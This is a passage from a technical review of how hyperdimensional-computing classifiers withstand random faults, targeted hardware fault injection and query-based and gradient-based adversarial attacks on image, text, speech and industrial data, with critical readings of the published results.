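More recent experiments had similar results. *LogHD* (2025) compared models that use the same amount of memory and found that bit flips did more damage to those with shorter vectors of more precise numbers. *XL-HD* (2026) flipped up to 15% of bits and reports smaller losses for its own model than for a neural network or OnlineHD, an earlier hyperdimensional classifier, even after cutting its vectors to a tenth of their length.

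All of these results concern bit flips that no attacker chose, and the theory behind them makes the same assumption. *DecoHD* (2025), which stores 32-bit numbers, kept more accuracy than OnlineHD at 10,000 components as the flip rate rose. The paper attributes this partly to flips in different parts of the model being independent, so that their effects do not accumulate in one direction. Wei and colleagues prove a theorem about hardware errors that assumes the flipped bits are random and make up less than half of those stored.

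Other accidental faults have given similar results. Some memory cells become stuck at 0 or 1 after many writes, and the survey reports almost no loss of accuracy when cells lasted only 1,000 writes. *HyDREA* simulated noise on a wireless link between devices that train a model together, and found the method 48 times as robust as comparable ones.

### RobustHD and the comparison with neural networks

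*Adaptive neural recovery for highly robust brain-like representation* (Poduval, Ni and colleagues, 2022) describes RobustHD, a system that looks for faulty components while it runs and regenerates them without labelled data. With 10% of bits flipped at random, RobustHD lost at most 0.53% in accuracy, while deep learning models lost more than 26.2%. The paper calls this a "random bit flip attack" and says that RobustHD provides security against bit-flip attacks. But an attacker who could choose which bits to flip would have no reason to choose them at random.

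RobustHD's result reflects its repair mechanism as well as the hypervectors themselves. An earlier system that the survey describes finds faulty blocks of memory from unusual distances between encoded inputs and class hypervectors, then replaces them and trains the new blocks. With 48.5% of the memory faulty, this raised accuracy from 16.02% to 95.05%. A method that looks for widespread damage may still miss a few well-chosen bit flips.

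Barkam, Jeon and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperdimensional Computing for Resilient Edge Learning*, made a broader comparison between a hyperdimensional model with 10,000 components, rounded to a small set of values, and a neural network with three convolutional layers. They damaged the stored weights of both, either by flipping bits or by shifting values as faulty cells in an experimental type of memory would. They tested both on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST (an extension of MNIST), with error probabilities of up to 80%. They presented the results as curves, described the hyperdimensional model's losses as minimal and claimed an improvement of up to 90% over the network.

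That description cannot hold over the whole range if each bit flips independently. At 50%, none of the stored data would remain, and at 80%, a binary model would tend to pick the least similar class. Either the hyperdimensional model fails by 50%, or the percentages refer to damaged components rather than bits. In a separate test on MNIST, a hyperdimensional clustering model, which groups images without labels, stayed accurate until the noise reached 50%.

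Below that level, the hyperdimensional classifier plausibly has an advantage over the convolutional network because it uses each component of a class hypervector only once per comparison. The network applies each weight at many positions in an image, so one damaged weight distorts many intermediate results.

### Noise in the input

A model can tolerate thousands of wrong bits in memory and still fail when the input is slightly noisy. In *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing*, Arpan Kusari trained three classifiers on clean MNIST images and tested them on altered ones, leaving the stored models undamaged. One used a standard pixel encoder with 10,000 components, one was a hyperdimensional classifier with a new encoder based on shapes, and one was a small convolutional network. The table gives the percentage of images each classified correctly.

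| Test images | Pixel encoder | Shape encoder | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.5 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Random noise on every pixel, standard deviation 0.1 | 9.8 | 88.8 | 11.4 |
| The same, standard deviation 0.2 | 6.9 | 76.9 | 11.0 |
| 10% of pixels set to black or white | 65.8 | 77.3 | 40.1 |
| Rotated by 20° | 18.3 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Small square covered (size 4) | 44.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
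| Shrunk to 75% | 14.9 | 92.3 | 94.4 |

Faint noise made the pixel encoder little better than guessing, which would score about 10%, and its answers were mostly the same few digits. The network did no better on noisy images, but it withstood rotation, shrinking and the covered square, which all badly affected the pixel encoder.

The probable cause is the table of brightness vectors. With the graded table described earlier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would move each pixel by about 8% of the brightness range, and the encoded image would still have a similarity of about 0.92 to the clean one before the majority vote. Kusari does not state which kind of table the pixel encoder uses, but the results fit independent brightness vectors like those in HDTest, because faint noise on every pixel did much more damage than completely changing 10% of the pixels.

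Retraining raised the pixel encoder's accuracy on clean images from 82.1% to 95.5%, but lowered its accuracy on images with a covered square from 62.2% to 44.5%.

The shape encoder converts outlines, holes and stroke directions into hypervectors, so it depends less on individual pixels. It must first separate the character from the background, which can fail in heavy noise. Its accuracy on EMNIST letters also fell from 89.4% on clean images to 5.1% when the letters were shrunk to 75% scale. These experiments used random noise and simple distortions. Changes chosen to do the most damage to each image would be at least as harmful.

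### Faults aimed at a particular answer

In the Karlsruhe doctoral thesis *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, Sapui (2026) tested faults chosen by an attacker. Sapui describes a "robustness mismatch", in which hyperdimensional computing's tolerance of errors hides weaknesses in the hardware that runs it. The HyFault attack briefly disturbs the supply voltage of a programmable chip while the chip compares a query hypervector with the class hypervectors. This corrupts the calculation but leaves the stored model unchanged. The attacker has physical access to the device and knows its design, but cannot read the class hypervectors directly.

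The attacker first selects inputs with a small margin. Flipping about 0.5% of the query hypervector's bits was enough to change the answer for these inputs. This was 2 to 5 bits with 1,000 components and 5 to 10 bits with 2,000. Longer vectors needed more flips but about the same share, consistent with the earlier flip calculation.

Timing was just as important. The least effective settings changed no answers, while the best ones caused misclassification in 89% of trials on MNIST. Sapui could also steer inputs towards a chosen wrong class:

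| Dataset | Intended change | Success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 to 9 | 85% |
| MNIST | 1 to 7 | 78% |
| ISOLET (spoken letters) | B to D | 78% |
| Heart data | normal to arrhythmia | 82% |
| Heart data | arrhythmia to normal | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | cat to dog | 75% |
| Human activity | walking to walking upstairs | 80% |

In every pair, the similarity scores of the two classes differed by at most 3%. The inputs were therefore already close to the chosen wrong class, and an attacker could not expect the same success rates with arbitrary inputs and target classes.

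Doubling the vector length from 1,000 to 2,000 components lowered the attack's success rate on MNIST by about three percentage points, so redundancy gave little protection but did not help the attacker. Sapui calls the contrast between random and targeted faults a "robustness paradox" and argues that redundancy becomes a liability under attack, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support.

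Targeted bit flips can also change the stored model. Sapui's comparison of published attacks includes one in which Liu and colleagues flipped bits in the associative memory using a method like Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing nearby ones. The attack caused about 90% misclassification. Such damage persists and can affect every later input, whereas a voltage disturbance affects only the calculation in progress.

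By the author's calculation, an attacker might need to flip only a few stored bits. Suppose a binary model has ten class hypervectors of 10,000 components each, and one input has a margin of 0.05. Each chosen flip in the rival class's hypervector raises its similarity to the query by 0.0002, so 250 flips close the gap. A test that flips 10% of the model at random changes 10,000 bits, forty times as many, and may leave the answer unchanged. Changing the answers to many different inputs would probably take more than 250 flips.

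Sapui's countermeasure reorders the components while the chip runs and combines them with random masks, so a well-timed disturbance no longer affects the same components each time. The attacker can still cause faults, but they resemble the random ones that the classifier tolerates. In repeated tests, the countermeasure reduced the attack's success rate from 89.7% to about 2.1% and lowered classification accuracy by 2 to 3%.

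Random fault injection is thus a reasonable test of resistance to an attacker who can damage a device but cannot control where. Such an attacker can still succeed by causing enough damage. Amrouch and colleagues measured how often memory cells fail at reduced voltage and injected errors at those rates. Accuracy held as the voltage fell from 0.8 to 0.6 volts, but at 0.5 volts it dropped to 40%, about 50 percentage points below normal. Circuits that detect and mask corrupted bits restored the accuracy at 0.5 volts.

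An attacker who can choose the bits, the input or the timing could do more damage with far fewer flips than randomly flipping 10% of the bits would. Measuring that risk requires searching for the fewest flips that change an answer, repeating the search over many inputs, and stating what access the attacker has to the model.

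## Attacks on image classifiers that use only queries

An attacker without physical access to a device can still send it images and read the labels it returns. Three studies from 2020 and 2021 tested this kind of attack on classifiers of handwritten digits. In each study, a program altered images without using the stored vectors and looked for wrong or inconsistent labels.

### Yang and Ren's genetic algorithm

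Yang and Ren attacked the standard digit classifier, using hypervectors with 10,000 components and a graded table of brightness vectors. Their attacker knows neither the stored vectors nor the training data. For each image, the classifier returns a label and ten Hamming distances, one to each class hypervector. Yang and Ren argue that this much information is normal, because neural networks typically return a probability for every class. A device that returned only labels would give their attacker much less information.

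The attacker wants any wrong answer, with as little change to the image as possible. Yang and Ren express both aims in one quantity to minimise. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one, t the true class and fₖ the Hamming distance to class k, then

g(x′) = max( min fₖ(x′) − fₜ(x′), −ε ), where the minimum runs over all classes k other than t

objective = g(x′) + c · ‖x′ − x‖

The difference inside g is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. It equals half the margin, so an image with a margin of 0.05 starts at 0.025. The small constant ε removes any reward for changing an image further once the classifier clearly gets it wrong. The last term penalises the size of the change, and c sets its weight. Yang and Ren measure size as the number of changed pixels, the L2 distance, or the largest change to any pixel (the L∞ distance).

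The attack uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a small population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best:

1. Make six copies of the image and add random noise to each.
2. Submit all six and calculate the objective from the returned distances.
3. Keep the best copy. If the classifier gets it wrong, stop.
4. Otherwise, pick pairs of parents at random, favouring copies with better scores.
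5. Make five children, each a weighted average of two parents. Add fresh noise with a probability of 5%, and bring any brightness outside the permitted range back to its limit.
6. Return to step 2 with the best copy and its five new companions.

The basic form of this search alters far more pixels than necessary. Yang and Ren therefore restrict the averaging and the fresh noise to pixels on or near the strokes of the digit. The program divides the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, assigns each block the brightness of its brightest pixel, and skips blocks that are completely dark.

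They also add a clean-up stage, which begins once the classifier gives a wrong answer. The program takes the altered pixels one by one and restores the original brightness. If the wrong answer disappears, it moves the pixel back towards its altered value, one step at a time, until the wrong answer returns. For one image of a 6 that the classifier was made to label as a 2, the three versions of the attack gave these results, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1:

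| Version | Pixels changed | L2 distance | Largest change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic genetic algorithm | 438 | 3.491 | 0.298 |
| Changes limited to the strokes | 218 | 2.245 | 0.296 |
| Changes limited, then cleaned up | 9 | 0.187 | 0.160 |

The attack changed nine pixels, about 1% of the image, by at most about 41 of the 255 brightness steps. But this 6 was probably easy to attack. Its figures match those of a 6 that Yang and Ren elsewhere list among the borderline images, which were hard to classify even before the attack. Another 6, which the classifier had labelled reliably, required changes to 113 pixels.

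The result of the clean-up stage also depends on the order in which it visits the pixels. Restoring one pixel leaves less room to restore later ones, so a different order might result in fewer changed pixels. The published pixel counts are enough for the attack to succeed but may not be the smallest possible.

### The effect of random tie-breaking

If the encoder breaks ties in its majority vote at random, the same image gets a slightly different query hypervector each time, and sometimes a different label. Yang and Ren measured this by classifying every test image 1,000 times. The classifier labelled about 70% of images correctly every time and got about 15% wrong almost every time. The label varied for the remaining 15% or so.

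These figures come from a weak classifier with many small margins. If two class hypervectors differ in 40% of their components, as in the earlier example, about 114 of the roughly 285 tied components affect the comparison. By the author's calculation, random ties then shift the margin by only about 0.002 in either direction, so an image whose label varies must have a margin close to zero.

For classifiers that break ties at random, Yang and Ren concentrated on images that had always been labelled correctly. They counted an attack as effective if the classifier mislabelled the altered image at least once. All ten images they illustrate, one per digit, met this standard. The attacks changed 160 to 289 pixels and typically took thousands of queries. The attack on the digit 2 took more than 7,000.

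This standard is easy to meet, and the algorithm's rules make it easier. The search stops at the first wrong answer, and the clean-up stage accepts a single wrong answer as proof that a pixel can stay as it is. When ties are broken at random, one wrong answer may be luck, and the classifier may label the same image correctly the next time. An attacker who needs a dependable error would have to submit each candidate several times, which multiplies the number of queries.

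A fixed rule, such as always choosing +1, removes the uncertainty. Yang and Ren attacked 200 correctly classified images of each digit, with a limit of 100,000 queries per image. The attack produced a wrong label for 78% of the 2,000 images, with the highest rates for 3, 5, 8 and 9. This success rate applies only to classifiers that use a fixed rule. The median number of queries was below 5,000 for every digit.

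Borderline images, whose labels would vary under random tie-breaking, cannot account for most of this success. They made up at most about 18% of the correctly classified images (15 in every 85). Even if the attack succeeded on all of them, it must have succeeded on about 73% of the others.

A person would still recognise the altered digits, but the changes were often easy to see. For most digits, the median number of changed pixels was around 100, and most L2 distances were between 2 and 4. An L2 distance of 3 spread evenly over 100 pixels changes each pixel by 0.3, or about 77 brightness steps.

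Yang and Ren illustrate thirty attacks, ten in each of three settings. The table gives the range for each setting, with the median in brackets.

| Ties | Images before the attack | Pixels changed | L2 distance | Largest change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | always correct | 160–289 (219) | 1.37–5.07 (3.02) | 0.27–0.97 (0.70) |
| Fixed | reliable | 72–301 (109) | 0.64–6.73 (1.18) | 0.18–0.96 (0.38) |
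| Fixed | borderline | 9–107 (44) | 0.18–1.12 (0.57) | 0.13–0.37 (0.21) |

Reliable images generally needed larger changes than borderline ones, although a sentence in the paper states the opposite. The paper's examples also make the attack look harder to notice than it usually was. Of the twenty examples with fixed ties, seventeen have an L2 distance below 2, and only one has a distance between 2 and 4, the range where most of the 2,000 attacks fell.

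Some attackers could probably manage with fewer queries. If a classifier compares plain sums and takes no majority vote, each pixel contributes separately to the class scores, as shown earlier. The attacker can submit the original image, then one copy per pixel with only that pixel inverted. These 785 queries measure the effect of each inversion, so the attacker can choose the best combination without further searching. With a majority vote, the measurements are only a starting point for a search. Rounding the returned distances to two decimal places would hide most of this information, because inverting one pixel usually changes a distance by much less than 0.01.

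### HDTest: mutating images until the label changes

Software engineers look for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of slightly altered inputs, a technique called fuzz testing. *HDTest*, by Ma and colleagues, applies this technique to a digit classifier with an accuracy of around 90%. The tool records the classifier's label for an image, makes several altered copies and submits them. If any copy gets a different label, the tool saves it and moves on to the next image. Otherwise it repeats the process with the three most promising copies. It discards copies that exceed a set distance from the original.

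The most promising copies are those whose hypervectors are least similar to the class hypervector of the original label:

fitness = 1 − cosine(class hypervector, query hypervector of the copy)

This guidance made the search only 12% faster on average than choosing copies without it, possibly because the fitness formula leaves out the other classes. A change can lower an image's similarity to its own class and to the nearest rival by the same amount, which raises the fitness but leaves the margin unchanged. Yang and Ren's objective avoids this by comparing the two similarities.

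Ma and colleagues tested four kinds of change. The distances and rounds in the table are averages, and the speeds are calculated from the time the tool took to find 1,000 images on a six-core desktop computer.

| Change | L1 distance | L2 distance | Rounds | Images found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise over the image | 2.91 | 0.38 | 1.46 | 347 |
| Random noise over the image | 0.58 | 0.09 | 12.18 | 263 |
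| Random values in one row or column | 9.45 | 0.65 | 7.94 | 525 |
| Shifting the image sideways or up and down | 10.19 | 0.68 | 4.25 | 679 |

The published figure of about 400 adversarial images a minute matches the average time across all four. Generating images with the two kinds of noise, which cause the least visible damage, took longer. Ma and colleagues describe the distances as normalised but don't define the scale, so they cannot safely be compared with Yang and Ren's.

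L1 and L2 distances are a poor measure of shifting, because shifting moves every pixel and makes them large even though the digit looks the same. Each round shifts the image by one pixel, and an average shift of 4.25 pixels was enough to change the label. One would expect this sensitivity from an encoder that compares brightness position by position.

The results for Gaussian noise depend heavily on the classifier's design. Every image takes at least one round, so an average of 1.46 rounds means that at least 54% of images changed label in the first. The guidance has no effect until the second round, so unguided noise was enough to change the labels of these images. The likely reason is that HDTest's classifier uses independent brightness vectors.

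The effect of noise depends on the table of brightness vectors, as a calculation made for this report shows. Suppose noise changes 40 of an image's 784 pixels by ten brightness steps each. With independent brightness vectors, each changed pixel counts as completely different, so the similarity between the old and new sums falls by 40/784, or about 0.05. With a graded table, it falls by 0.05 × 10/255, or about 0.002. The faint noise that fooled HDTest's classifier might therefore have had little effect on Yang and Ren's.

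HDTest counts any change from the classifier's original answer, without checking the true label. A small share of the images it finds may therefore be ones the classifier had already misclassified, and some changes may even have corrected the answer. The classifier also breaks ties at random, so some labels might have changed if the same image had simply been submitted again. Ma and colleagues do not report a test with unaltered images that would show how many.

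The difficulty varied by digit, with images of 1 taking the most rounds and images of 9 relatively few. Ma and colleagues attribute this to shape, since a 1 resembles only a 7, while a 9 resembles several other digits. The number of rounds did not reliably indicate how much an image changed. Images of 6 also took many rounds but ended up closer to their originals than images of 1 did.

An attacker who sees only labels can use the same method but choose at random which copies to keep. *Testing and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Hyperdimensional Computing* (Ma, Rosing and Jiao, 2023) compared the two versions on four image datasets with an extended tool called TestHD. Seeing similarity scores reduced the distances by only 2 to 4% on three datasets and not at all on the fourth. Hiding the scores would therefore do little to stop this kind of search, though it would disable Yang and Ren's.

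### HDXplore: disagreement between models

A developer can also find suspicious inputs by giving the same image to several classifiers and checking whether they disagree. In *HDXplore*, Thapa, Ma and Jiao (2021) trained three classifiers on the same 30,000 digits. All three had the same design and an accuracy of about 81%, but each had its own random position and brightness vectors. The method needs only the classifiers' predicted labels, not the correct answers.

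The three classifiers disagreed on 966 of 30,000 further images before anyone had altered them. Thapa and colleagues then took the images on which all three agreed and changed them in four ways:

- They skewed the image by distorting its pixels by a random amount.
- They set 100 randomly chosen pixels to black.
- They reduced the brightness of the whole image.
- They bent the image as if it were drawn on a rubber sheet.

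These changes produced about 4,000 more disagreements, at a rate of three to four per second. If HDXplore tried every change on every image, as the published algorithm specifies, it made about 116,000 altered images, and roughly 3.4% of them caused a disagreement. It applies each change once and does not search for a more effective version. Many of the 100 blackened pixels would already have been black, since most of a digit image is background.

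The classifiers compare plain sums and have no ties to break, so random tie-breaking does not explain these disagreements. When two classifiers give different labels for a legible digit, at least one must be wrong. However, an error does not always produce a disagreement, since all three can make the same mistake.

The classifiers seem to have made the same mistake much more often than they disagreed. A classifier with 81% accuracy mislabels about 5,700 of 30,000 images. Even if it was wrong on all 966 disputed images, the other two classifiers gave the same wrong label as it did on about 4,700 others. This is the author's own estimate, and it assumes that accuracy was similar on these images.

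So most errors came from the encoder design and training images that the three classifiers shared, and relatively few came from their particular random vectors. This agrees with the earlier derivation, in which models with different random vectors approach the same boundary as the number of components grows. It also means that comparing models misses the weaknesses they share.

Thapa and colleagues do not report the distances between original and altered images or the share of images for which some alteration caused a misclassification. HDXplore is more useful for choosing which images a developer should label and use for retraining than for measuring how easily someone could mislead a classifier.

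### Comparisons still missing

Yang and Ren's result with fixed ties is the clearest evidence that keeping the random vectors secret does not protect a classifier that reveals its distances. It is less clear how much the attacker gains from searching, because none of the three studies reports how often random noise with the same L2 distance as each adversarial example also changes the label. For HDTest, the large share of images that failed in the first round suggests that searching might gain little over random noise.

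None of the three studies ran the same attack on a neural network. Yang and Ren mention that query attacks on networks typically need 10,000 queries or more, but those attacks used other datasets, so the lower number for their own classifier does not show that it is easier to fool. Barkam, Jeon and colleagues later presented what they describe as the first comparison of hyperdimensional classifiers and neural networks under attack, in *Comprehensive Analysis of Hyperdimensional Computing against Gradient Based Attacks*.

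The attacked models were also much less accurate than current hyperdimensional models, which reach around 95 to 97% on the same digits. As of October 2026, there appear to be no published query attacks on these stronger models or on models that sort colour photographs into ten classes. The closest case is one of the TestHD datasets, which takes some of its images from CIFAR-10, but the task is only to detect whether a picture contains a face.

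Higher accuracy may not make a classifier harder to attack, since retraining made Kusari's pixel encoder worse at recognising partly covered digits. Repeating Yang and Ren's attack on the same classifier before and after retraining would show whether retraining also makes it more vulnerable to deliberate changes.

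## Attacks on text, speech and industrial data

A pixel's brightness can change slightly without anyone noticing, but any change to a letter produces a different character. A change to text counts as small if readers still understand the message the same way. An altered recording must still sound like the original word, and an altered record of network traffic must still describe traffic that could occur. These conditions are harder to check than the distances used to measure changes to images, and the main studies, published between 2021 and 2023, did little to check them.

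### How one changed letter affects a text

Text classifiers usually encode short groups of consecutive letters, called n-grams. In the spam filters that Zhang, Wang and Jiao (2023), in *Adversarial Attack on Hyperdimensional Computing-based NLP Applications*, attacked, the item memory holds 37 random hypervectors: one for each letter, one for each digit, and one shared by the space and all other signs. The program encodes the group "lik" much like the word "good" in the earlier example, except that here the first letter shifts furthest:

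G(lik) = ρ²(L) ⊙ ρ(I) ⊙ K, where ρ is a shift by one place

It then moves along by one letter, encodes "ike" in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The sum of all the groups' hypervectors is the query hypervector.

The message "I liked the new mobile" has 22 characters, including spaces, and therefore 20 groups of three. Changing the k to an n turns "liked" into "lined" and replaces three groups at once:

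lik, ike, ked → lin, ine, ned

Each new group shares two letters with the one it replaces, but their vectors are near-orthogonal because binding to a different letter vector gives an unrelated product. The old and new messages share 17 of 20 groups, so their cosine is about 0.85. *HW/SW Co-design for Reliable TCAM-based In-memory Brain-inspired Hyperdimensional Computing* (2022) reports the highest accuracy for language recognition with groups of four. At that size, the same typo replaces four of 19 groups and the cosine is 0.79. In a text with 900 groups of three, changing one letter would leave the cosine at about 0.997.

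The sum doesn't record where in the text a group occurred. Inserting a word at the start therefore leaves nearly all groups intact, whereas shifting an image by a few pixels can change its label. Zhang and colleagues tested only replacements, but a spammer could also add harmless words to move the sum towards the other class.

Their formula for the encoder multiplies the three letter vectors, as above, but their text and diagram add them. With addition, each letter would contribute the same three shifted copies of its vector regardless of its position, except near the ends of the input. The total would therefore reflect how often each letter occurs and contain almost no information about order.

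### Replacing words with synonyms

Zhang and colleagues trained three classifiers, one each on text messages, YouTube comments and hotel reviews. The first two detect spam, and the third separates truthful from deceptive reviews. The attacker can submit texts and see their cosine similarity to both classes, but doesn't know the encoder or the training data.

For each word, the attacker takes ten candidate synonyms from a table of word vectors adjusted to place synonyms close together. The attacker leaves common words such as "is" and "the" unchanged and may replace at most 30% of the words. An exhaustive search tries every one-word replacement, then every two-word combination, and so on until time runs out. A greedy search tries every one-word replacement, keeps the best and repeats.

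Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the best replacement. The first uses only the rise in similarity to the wrong class. The second adds the fall in similarity to the original class, and the sum equals the reduction in the margin. The second method produced 30.4% more adversarial texts and was faster. The table gives the percentage of texts whose label changed.

| Texts | Average length in words | Exhaustive search | Greedy, wrong class only | Greedy, margin |
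|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 18 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| YouTube comments | 20 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| Hotel reviews | 170 | 25.7 | 60.5 | 89.5 |

The paper's headline figure of 89% applies only to long reviews. The 30% limit allows about 50 replacements in an average review but only five in a text message. Exhaustive search did best on short texts, probably because a greedy search can get stuck with a poor first replacement. Reviews have too many combinations for an exhaustive search to try in the time allowed.

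Some texts needed very few replacements. In one review, changing "nice" to "lovely" and "need" to "needs" was enough to change the predicted class, although this altered only about 1% of the letter groups. The review must have had a tiny margin between the two classes. Truthful and deceptive reviews use much the same English, so their class hypervectors probably share most of their letter groups.

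The replacements often keep the meaning but not the grammar. The altered review contains "if you needs", and one YouTube comment became "king of rapper". Zhang and colleagues did not ask readers to judge the altered texts. Spam may still work with poor grammar, but grammatical mistakes make a fake hotel review less convincing.

The success rates also count label changes in both directions, so they don't show how often spam passed as genuine. Replacing "liked" with "enjoyed" in the earlier message, for example, made the filter label a genuine message as spam, which doesn't help a spammer.

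In a 2022 study summarised in a survey by Ma and colleagues, Moraliyage and colleagues tested three existing attack tools on a hyperdimensional classifier that identifies European languages from groups of three letters. PWWS and TextFooler, which replace words, lowered its accuracy by about 15.5% and 7% respectively. DeepWordBug, which can alter single letters, did much less damage. The pattern was similar when classifying news by topic. The hyperdimensional model withstood letter changes better than convolutional and recurrent networks did, but word changes worse.

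Letter groups may explain both results. A typo changes three groups, while replacing a seven-letter word can change nine. A network that looks up whole words may not recognise a misspelt word, so a typo would harm it more.

### Spoken letters

VoiceHD classifies recordings of spoken letter names. It encodes a recording much as the digit classifier encodes an image, with sound features (called bins) in place of pixels and the amplitude of each bin in place of brightness.

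In *Adversarial Attacks on Voice Recognition Based on Hyper Dimensional Computing*, Chen and Li (2021) attacked hyperdimensional voice recognition with differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm used on images. Differential evolution creates a new candidate from the difference between existing ones, mixes it with another, and keeps the result if it scores better. The search decides which bins to alter and by how much. To limit the damage to the recording, Chen and Li altered either as few bins as possible or more of them by small amounts.

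The attack caused a wrong answer in up to 85.7% of cases, and the letter w was among the easier targets. This figure cannot be compared with the success rates for attacks on images, because the survey by Ma and colleagues gives no numerical limit on the changes and no success rate for random changes of the same size.

The dataset, ISOLET, also supplies only 617 numbers calculated from each recording, not the sound itself. To attack a device through its microphone, someone would have to produce a sound that yields the altered numbers and that people still hear as the original letter. It isn't clear that such a sound exists.

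### Bearing faults and the case for resilience

Factories use vibration sensors to detect worn machine parts. Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2022), in *RES-HD*, tested a hyperdimensional classifier on a standard dataset of vibrations from bearings, with nine kinds of fault and a normal condition. Sensor readings can be encoded by binding each feature to its value, as in VoiceHD, but this classifier multiplies a window of 100 readings x by random weights Bᵢ and adds a random phase bᵢ:

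Hᵢ(x) = cos(x·Bᵢ + bᵢ) · sin(x·Bᵢ), for each of 10,000 components

The attacker has the training and test data but knows nothing about the target model. They train a convolutional network as a substitute and calculate its gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each reading would increase the network's error. The simplest of the four attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every reading by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

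x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient), with ε = 0.1

Two other attacks take 100 smaller steps within the same limit. As the paper describes it, the fourth replaces each input with its FGSM version, so it may add little. Gungor and colleagues do not state the scale of the readings, so it is hard to judge how large a change of 0.1 is.

They gave the altered readings to the hyperdimensional classifier and eight neural networks, then divided each model's accuracy before the attack by its accuracy afterwards. A ratio of 1 means no loss of accuracy. All eight networks contain a recurrent part, which processes readings in sequence, and six also contain convolutional layers. The table groups the networks by how much of the substitute's design they share. Each cell gives the ratios for the two sensors, at the drive end and fan end of the motor.

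| Recurrent part | Combined with the substitute's full design | Combined with one convolutional layer | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2.30 / 2.77 | 1.54 / 1.69 | – |
| LSTM | 2.52 / 2.69 | 1.59 / 1.42 | 1.52 / 1.45 |
| GRU | 2.77 / 2.52 | 1.58 / 1.56 | 1.42 / 1.42 |

The hyperdimensional classifier had the best ratios, 1.24 and 1.30. It kept roughly 80% of its accuracy, compared with about 70% for the best network and less than 40% for the worst.

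But networks that contained the substitute's design lost far more than otherwise similar ones that did not. The ranking therefore partly measures how closely each model resembles the substitute, and the hyperdimensional classifier resembles it least. Gungor and colleagues attribute the networks' losses to this resemblance. In a later version of the paper, *HD-I-IoT*, they attribute the hyperdimensional classifier's result to its non-linear encoder, though they tested no other encoder.

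A calculation by the author suggests that the encoder does not remove the effect of the change. The product in the formula equals half of sin(2x·Bᵢ + bᵢ), minus a constant that is the same for every input. FGSM changes each of the 100 readings by 0.1, which is a total L2 distance of 1. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution, as published, the readings are not rescaled, and the constant is left out, the similarity between the old and new encodings falls to exp(−2), or about 0.14. The loss is more likely small because changes chosen to mislead a convolutional network lower the similarity to all classes by comparable amounts, much as random flips do.

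The paper's claim of "up to 67.5% higher resiliency" comes from a comparison with one of the weakest networks at a single training size. Against the best network, the average improvement was 10.9% for one sensor and 8.0% for the other. With very little training data, the hyperdimensional model was not the most resilient. Gungor and colleagues also report the ratios without the underlying accuracies, and a classifier that guessed at random would score 1, the highest possible score.

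Researchers still cite the study. *D2H-AD* (2026), a paper on hyperdimensional anomaly detection, includes it among its references.

### Network intrusion and an attack aimed at the classifier

In *Adversarial-HD*, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023) attacked a hyperdimensional classifier that used records of traffic, device logs and resource use to recognise normal activity and 18 kinds of attack in an industrial network. Its encoder applied a random projection followed by the sign step, producing vectors with 1,000 components.

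The attack makes several altered versions of each record and tries them on the classifier:

1. Train a convolutional network on the same data and use five gradient methods, including FGSM, to alter the records. Make four more versions with random noise.
2. Find the two methods whose results differ most from each other.
3. For each record, submit both versions and keep one that changes the classifier's label. If both do, keep the one whose hypervector is farther from the class hypervector.
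4. Add another method and repeat, until the classifier's performance stops falling.

At ε = 0.1, this process selected six methods and had a success rate of 77.2%, compared with 49.3% for FGSM, the most effective single method. Accuracy fell to 35.9%, compared with 51.6% under FGSM. At ε = 0.5, the success rate was 97.6% and accuracy was 9.4%.

Gungor and colleagues define the success rate as the share of misclassified records, but the rate they report is higher than the 64.1% implied by an accuracy of 35.9%. They probably counted every record whose label changed, including corrections of mistakes. If so, the attack corrected the label of at least 13% of the records. The fall in accuracy is therefore the safer measure.

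Most of the gain over FGSM comes from having up to six attempts per record instead of one. The distance in step 3 serves only to choose among versions that have already changed the label, so it cannot raise the number of changed labels. An attacker who sees only the labels could therefore change just as many.

The practical threat is harder to estimate, because Gungor and colleagues describe no check that the altered records remain valid. Adding 0.1 to every feature could produce a fractional number of packets or a total that no longer matches its parts. Even if a record were valid, an attacker would have to produce it with an intrusion that still works. Some errors also would not help an intruder, since mistaking ransomware for a password attack would still raise an alarm. The paper does not report how often malicious records passed as normal.

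### Why the two studies disagree

The way the attacks were targeted explains only part of the difference between the results of *RES-HD* and *Adversarial-HD*. *RES-HD* transferred attacks made for a neural network. *Adversarial-HD* generated altered records from a convolutional network's gradients or from noise, and used the hyperdimensional model only to choose among them. That choice accounts for the fall in accuracy from 51.6% to 35.9%, but not for the damage done by FGSM alone, which was a transferred attack like those in *RES-HD*.

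The rest could come from the data, the encoder, the vector length or the scale of ε, all of which may differ between the studies. The second classifier may not have been much more fragile. By the first study's measure, its ratio under FGSM would be 1.94 if its accuracy on unaltered records were perfect. A lower starting accuracy would bring the ratio closer to the 1.24 and 1.30 in *RES-HD*.

Neither study calculated gradients through the hyperdimensional classifier itself. The cosine and sine encoder in *RES-HD* is differentiable, so a white-box attacker could do this directly. The classifier's resilience to attacks transferred from other models therefore does not show how well it would withstand a white-box attack.

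## Attacks that use gradients, and comparisons with neural networks

An attacker who has the whole model can calculate how each pixel affects the answer, then change all the pixels at once in the direction that makes an error more likely. In two papers from 2023, Barkam and colleagues did this to hyperdimensional classifiers and concluded that they withstand such attacks better than neural networks do. However, the tests don't show whether the hyperdimensional model is harder to fool in general or only with these methods.

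### From class similarities back to pixels

Standard hyperdimensional training never calculates a gradient, but one exists as long as every step from the pixels to the class similarities is smooth. Barkam and colleagues used the same cosine and sine encoder as *RES-HD*. In the steps below, zᵢ stands for Bᵢ·x, the image multiplied by the random weights of component i. The program works forwards as follows:

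1. It encodes the image: Hᵢ = cos(zᵢ + bᵢ) · sin(zᵢ), for each component i.
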